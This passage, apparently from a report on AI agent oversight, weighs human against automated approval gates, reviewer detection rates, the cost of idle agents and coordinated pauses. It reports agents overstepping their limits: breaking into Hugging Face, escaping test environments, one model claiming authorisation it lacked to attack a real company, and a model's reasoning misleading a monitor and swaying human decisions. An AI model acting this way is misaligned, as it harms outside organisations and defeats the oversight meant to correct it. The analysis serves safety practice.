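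Yan's results also suggest deciding in advance how to respond if the agent uses the dummy token. Every attempt to read private data in that experiment was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the participants needed. Only 10 of 35 people chose one, while 23 chose "ask". A plan to "consider" any use of the token is an "ask" rule, and the reviewer may find a reason to excuse it. The ladder instead sends the agent back to isolation after any use, a rule set before anyone is waiting for a decision.

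*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that an organisation should measure what its reviewers detect, not just confirm that an approval step exists. Anthropic's swapped command was a test of this kind. The software company could mix practice records, some containing a hidden violation, with real ones. Approving a practice record would not give any agent new permissions.

This would measure reviewers' performance, but none of these experiments shows that it improves it. The measurement is also rough when there are few records. A reviewer who catches seven faults out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Six real gates could never provide enough data, so the company would have to build a stock of practice records and test several reviewers on them.

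**A second reviewer.** Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9$ per cent of the time, so together they catch 91 per cent. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing and together they catch 70 per cent. In general, if the second reviewer catches a share $c$ of the faults that the first one misses, the pair catches

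$$0.7 + 0.3c.$$

If $c$ is half of what independence would give, the pair catches 80.5 per cent. The pair can also catch more than 91 per cent if each reviewer looks for what the other tends to miss. The software company would gain more from pairing a database engineer with a security specialist than from pairing two database engineers, particularly if both reviewers write down their decisions before they talk.

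None of the approval experiments had two people review the same action, but Anthropic's test shows how much human and automated review overlap. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused about 15 per cent of those, but only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 that the check let through. The testers tended to miss what the check missed, and adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

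An AI system can read every log and point the reviewer to the suspicious parts, but the reviewer has to know when to believe it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9 per cent of items, so a team that always knew whom to trust could have gained that much over the AI alone. Simply combining the two judgements gained 0.4 percentage points. An assistant could also steer the decision. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case cites the company's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. The assistant should therefore point to particular lines in the log that the reviewer can open, and should not recommend approval.

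### The case for replacing the reviewer

If a person adds only half a percentage point to an automated check, an operator might reasonably ask whether the person is needed. Anthropic's automated check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, against 13.6 per cent for the testers, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. It can also improve quickly. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

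Results from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

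Wang and colleagues defend human involvement partly by noting that, in April 2026, none of the 21 agent systems they examined relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument has weakened since August, when Anthropic made its automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. Manual approval is a fallback when the check keeps blocking the agent.

Their stronger argument is that whatever misleads an agent may also mislead an AI model that judges it. The external review of the safety case raises the same concern about copies of one model, which can all fail in the same way, and about monitoring software that AI systems helped write. One example is the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled.

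Anthropic designed its check with this in mind. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. This removes one shared weakness but leaves others. The check missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Claude Opus 4.7 made much the same mistake when it claimed authorisation to test a real company's system. Hiding the agent's explanations doesn't prevent this mistake when both models infer permission too readily.

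People have blind spots too, and the six commands out of 116 suggest that some are the same. A human reviewer is most useful for knowing what the logs don't contain. The head of security may know that the token belonged to a contractor who left last month, or that another team is about to move the customer database. A person can also refuse to decide until the engineers run another test. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and returning an agent to a database it has already damaged is one such change.

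The operator can use both human and automated review by letting the automated reviewer refuse a step but never approve one. If it flags a step, the human reviewer should need a written reason and a second person's agreement to dismiss the flag. That would slow some harmless steps, but it would make it harder to repeat the mistake that Anthropic's reviewers made.

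## What does it cost to keep a capable agent idle, and when is waiting worth it?

Extra checks at the gate take time, and the operator loses the work the agent would have done in that time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the total losses from a pause, though both have disclosed some of them. Even with rough figures, an operator can compare the losses from another day of review with the harm that day might prevent.

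### What an idle agent costs

An operator who isolates or restricts an agent usually loses mostly the work it would otherwise have done. OpenAI's figures for its own research organisation give some idea of the scale. By mid-August 2026, agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

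These figures measure how much the agents ran, and the value of their work is harder to estimate. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so a day of agent work also uses some of a person's day. The dollar amounts use OpenAI's public prices, which are well above its own costs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a December 2025 report that put OpenAI's margin on computing at 70 per cent. At that margin, $600 of use costs OpenAI about $180. Stopping the agent saves that money, so the net loss is the value of the work minus the saving.

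The loss from unused computing capacity seems to be mainly short-term. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work around the new restrictions. By the time OpenAI put extra limits on Astra in August, researchers could switch quickly, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the capacity that Astra lost.

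Repairs also take staff away from other work. Starting in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), 150 of them would cost $5 million a month, not counting the value of the unbuilt features. This effort began before the July incidents, so it isn't part of the cost of Anthropic's summer pauses.

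The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in has the best-documented cost. By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of processor time searching more than 7 billion logs. Three experts on AI infrastructure told Forlini that this processor time was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips. OpenAI may have used processors budgeted for research instead of paying for more, and so done less research. One of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Fortune cautions that outsiders can't know the total, and OpenAI has said only that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays".

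Bringing the models back under supervision also costs OpenAI money, because its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to their computing costs for as long as they run. If an agent's work is worth much more than its computing, monitoring it costs far less than leaving it idle.

A pause can also delay the safety research that would help end it. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to its hardened systems, but on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move. Anthropic's pause in external cyber evaluations stopped tests that measure how dangerous its unreleased models are.

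Keeping a capable agent idle also hurts defenders, because it can't find software flaws for them to fix. During one test of its ability to attack software, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. Shortly before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate security work, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities at first.

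Finally, people who lose an agent may turn to a less supervised one. At the software company, an engineer under pressure could paste the billing code into an agent on a personal account, where the company has no logs and no way to stop it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on this, but in August Anthropic was building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

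### When another day of review pays for itself

Another day of review is worth it while

$$\text{fall in incident probability} \times \text{loss from an incident} > \text{idle cost of the day}.$$

In an invented case, a large company loses $200,000 for every day its agent stays isolated, and another incident would cost it $50 million. A day of review is therefore worth the delay only if it cuts the probability of an incident by at least 0.4 percentage points, since 0.4 per cent of $50 million is $200,000.

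Suppose the agent would have a 4 per cent chance of causing an incident if the company restored it immediately. Reviewers find the obvious problems first and make slower progress after that, so after $t$ days of review the probability is

$$p(t) = 0.04\,e^{-t/5}.$$

The probability then falls by $0.008\,e^{-t/5}$ a day. This rate reaches the threshold of 0.004 when $e^{-t/5}$ is one half, after $5 \ln 2$, or about 3.5 days. The first day of review prevents about $360,000 of expected loss. The fourth prevents about $199,000, slightly less than it costs. When the company ends the review at 3.5 days, the agent still has a 2 per cent chance of causing an incident.

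The probability falls only because people are testing and repairing the agent, so a day when nobody reads the evidence causes the same loss as any other idle day without preventing anything.

Results may also arrive all at once, and then judging each day separately can mislead. Suppose a six-day test would lower the probability from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but only when it finishes. A company deciding day by day would never start the test, because the first day appears to achieve nothing. Yet the whole test costs $1.2 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected loss. When stopping a test halfway wouldn't be useful, the operator should weigh the cost of the whole test against its full benefit.

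### What partial service changes

Suppose the company can move the agent to a restricted step that recovers 60 per cent of its value, with negligible added risk. Each further day of review then costs $80,000, so review is worth continuing until it lowers the probability of an incident by less than 0.16 percentage points a day. That takes about 8 days and leaves a 0.8 per cent chance of an incident after full restoration. The review is more than twice as long, but the combined idle cost and expected loss falls from about $1.7 million to about $1.0 million.

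A restricted agent is rarely free of risk, though. If it has a 0.06 per cent chance each day of causing the $50 million incident, the expected harm is $30,000 a day. Another day of review then costs $110,000, including that harm, and the company should stop reviewing after about 6.5 days. At 0.24 per cent a day, the expected harm equals the $120,000 of work recovered, so partial service is no better than isolation. Above that rate, the company should keep the agent isolated during the review.

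A well-chosen restriction also reduces the possible loss. If the restricted agent could do at most $5 million of damage, partial service would remain worthwhile at up to ten times the daily probability of damage. Evidence from the agent's restricted work may also speed up the review, if someone has time to read it.

An operator can offer partial service only if it can separate what it restores from what it withholds. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. The order did not concern restoring an agent after a fault, but an operator whose only credential opens every system would likewise have to restore access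 to all of them or none.

### When cases wait for a reviewer

A company with many agents also has to consider how long each case waits for a reviewer. Suppose cases join a single queue at random times, and a review team can decide 10 a day on average. If the time each review takes also varies randomly, the standard formula for the average time to a decision, in days, is

$$\text{time to a decision} = \frac{1}{\text{daily capacity} - \text{daily arrivals}}.$$

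A decision takes half a day on average with 8 arrivals a day, and 2 days with 9.5. The delay quadruples when arrivals rise by less than a fifth because a team with little spare time recovers slowly whenever several cases arrive together. The average number of agents waiting rises from 4 to 19. If each idle agent costs $1,000 a day, the cost of the queue rises from $4,000 to $19,000 a day.

Raising the team's capacity from 10 cases a day to 11 would cut the delay from 2 days to 16 hours. Reviewers' free time keeps the queue short, but a manager may find the added capacity hard to justify when the reviewers already have some free time.

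A review queue keeps growing when cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them. Anthropic seems to have reached that point in the spring of 2026, when a person had to rule on every flagged training environment and faults began to outpace the company's ability to filter or fix them. Its month-long freeze on changes kept new work out of the queue while staff rebuilt the review process. The stricter specification that came with the freeze should also reduce the number of faulty environments to rule on later. Anthropic hasn't published the number of cases or its reviewers' capacity, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from judging environments and how much from repairing them.

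Reviewers can also shorten a queue by reading less. If the team skimmed the logs and reviewed 12 cases a day instead of 10, the average delay at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from 2 days to less than half a day. A company that measured only delays would count this as an improvement, so it should also measure how many planted faults the reviewers catch.

### Where the calculation fails

The answer of 3.5 days depends heavily on the figures behind it. The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented case.

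| Assumption | Worthwhile review | Chance of an incident afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3.5 days | 2% |
| The initial probability is 2%, not 4% | None | 2% |
| The initial probability is 8% | 6.9 days | 2% |
| The loss is $500 million | 15 days | 0.2% |
| The company counts only $20 million of the $50 million loss | None | 4% |
| Competition doubles the idle cost to $400,000 a day | None | 4% |
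| Competitors also wait, which halves the idle cost to $100,000 a day | 6.9 days | 1% |

Nobody can tell an operator whether its repaired agent has a 2 or an 8 per cent chance of causing an incident, yet in the example that difference determines whether the agent should be reviewed for a week or not at all. One of the seven restarts at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier failed within about a day, but seven very different cases, all published by the companies themselves, are too few to estimate a failure rate for other operators.

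The operator can still compare what each mistake would cost. In the example, a company that reviews for 6.9 days when the initial probability is actually 2 per cent wastes about $0.6 million. A company that restores the agent immediately when the probability is actually 8 per cent ends up about $1.6 million worse off than it could have been. If both probabilities seem equally plausible, the 6.9-day review is the better choice.

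An operator that counts only its own losses, and not those of outsiders, will stop waiting too early. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of what the agents had done, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The request doesn't measure the damage, but it shows that an outsider's claim can far exceed the few million dollars of computing that OpenAI spent on its investigation.

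Operators do bear some of this harm indirectly. Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the break-in to affect its share price when it goes public. A company with no public reputation to protect has less reason to worry. So the approver should count the whole loss, no matter who would bear it.

If nobody can put a ceiling on the possible harm, almost any reduction in its probability seems to justify another day of review, and the review never ends. A very large but finite loss causes a similar problem when it could bankrupt the operator, because a bankrupt operator doesn't benefit from having made a decision that was good on average. In both cases, the operator should withhold the permission that makes such a loss possible, and weigh the cost of delay against the expected harm only for the remaining permissions.

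A competitor that keeps working can make each idle day much more expensive, because customers who leave during a pause may never return. In the table, the added cost removes the case for any review, even though the agent is just as dangerous as before. If every company reasons this way, they will all restore their agents early, even if each would have preferred that everyone waited.

Promises to pause are difficult to keep under these conditions. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models in certain circumstances, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or limiting some work, but that neither was stopping.

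### Restoring sooner, waiting longer, or waiting together

The argument for restoring the agent sooner is strongest when the next step is small and reversible. The operator loses the agent's work every day it sits idle, whether or not it is still faulty, while further review helps less as the reviewers run out of obvious things to check. Eventually, they will learn more from an hour of closely watched work than from another day of replays. Waiting can also prevent less harm than it appears to, because people move to other tools and researchers move their computing to other models. And if every reported fault leads to a month without the agent, staff will stop reporting them.

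The failed restart of 7 July, which OpenAI made without a full diagnosis, is the best argument for waiting longer. Even if each idle day had cost a hypothetical $1 million, the cost of the computing power OpenAI later used for the investigation would have covered 4 to 15 more days of diagnosis. This relies on hindsight, and a longer diagnosis might not have found the flaw. But OpenAI still had more to learn in July, and the people who know how little they have learned are often the ones who want to restart.

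The reviewers' recent findings are a better guide than either general argument. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, its testing agents found several ways to escape from their environments. A team that is still finding serious faults should keep looking, because its estimate of the remaining risk is probably too low. If several days of determined testing have found nothing new, another day is less likely to find anything. The operator must still allow for faults that this kind of testing can't reveal.

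Several proposals in 2026 aimed to make waiting less of a disadvantage by having competitors wait together. After the Hugging Face break-in, AI researchers and executives signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Fortune described it as a call for coordination between countries, by implication the United States and China. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate pauses like OpenAI's across companies and countries. Anthropic, some of whose leaders signed the letter, said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

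Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. A company that waits also needs to know that its rivals are waiting, and a training run is easier to hide than a closed factory. An agreement that covered only one kind of model might achieve little, since OpenAI's restrictions on Astra mostly moved the computing to its other models. OpenAI similarly argued that discussions of pace should also cover how to use the computing power that new controls free up.

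Coordination would help most with restarts like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a few rivals watch each other closely. They could agree, for example, that nobody resumes training after a serious escape until an outside evaluator has retested the environment. The software company would gain little from such an agreement because its competitors are other software companies, which aren't party to it.

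### Cheaper ways to wait

An operator can lose less from a pause, without making the gate any easier to pass, by restoring safety work first, because that work is the most likely to shorten the rest of the pause. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the computing power it gave to Astra-class training experiments for runs meant to test its safety and security improvements. At the software company, the agent could start with the tests that the reviewer needs. The reviewer should still check what each task involves, because once safety work gets priority, every team has a reason to describe its work that way.

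Switching to an older model recovers more ordinary work. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers who could switch to one of them lost only the difference in quality.

But an older model may behave worse. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the Hugging Face break-in began and placed tempting targets around them in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI had used lessons from the break-in when it prepared Astra, so the comparison may favour the newer model. The operator should still test the substitute on the original incident, in case it would do what the isolated agent did, and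 give it only the permissions the work requires.

If security, behaviour and data specialists each need two days, reviewing in parallel takes two days instead of six, which saves $800,000 in the invented case. Specialists who work separately are also less likely to copy each other's mistakes. But if one of them finds a reason to refuse on the first day, the other two may have wasted their time. Parallel review therefore suits agents that are expensive to keep idle better than a long queue of cheaper ones, where the same specialists could be deciding other cases.

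Preparing evidence before any incident probably helps most. The operator can keep a list of every credential and running copy, store enough of each session to replay it, write tests that the repair team will never see, and name the approver. Suppose this preparation lets reviewers reduce the risk twice as fast, so that the probability of an incident falls as $e^{-t/2.5}$. The company would reach the original 2 per cent in about 1.7 days instead of 3.5. If it kept reviewing until another day was no longer worthwhile, it would still take 3.5 days, but would end with a 1 per cent chance of an incident instead of 2. The preparation costs money, though one replay system can serve every later incident.

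Preparation helps only if it covers the part of the company where the fault occurs. In the spring, Anthropic tightened its internal systems and the monitoring of its own agents, but it overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It discovered its models' attacks on real companies only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of its own break-in prompted it to search the records of past tests.
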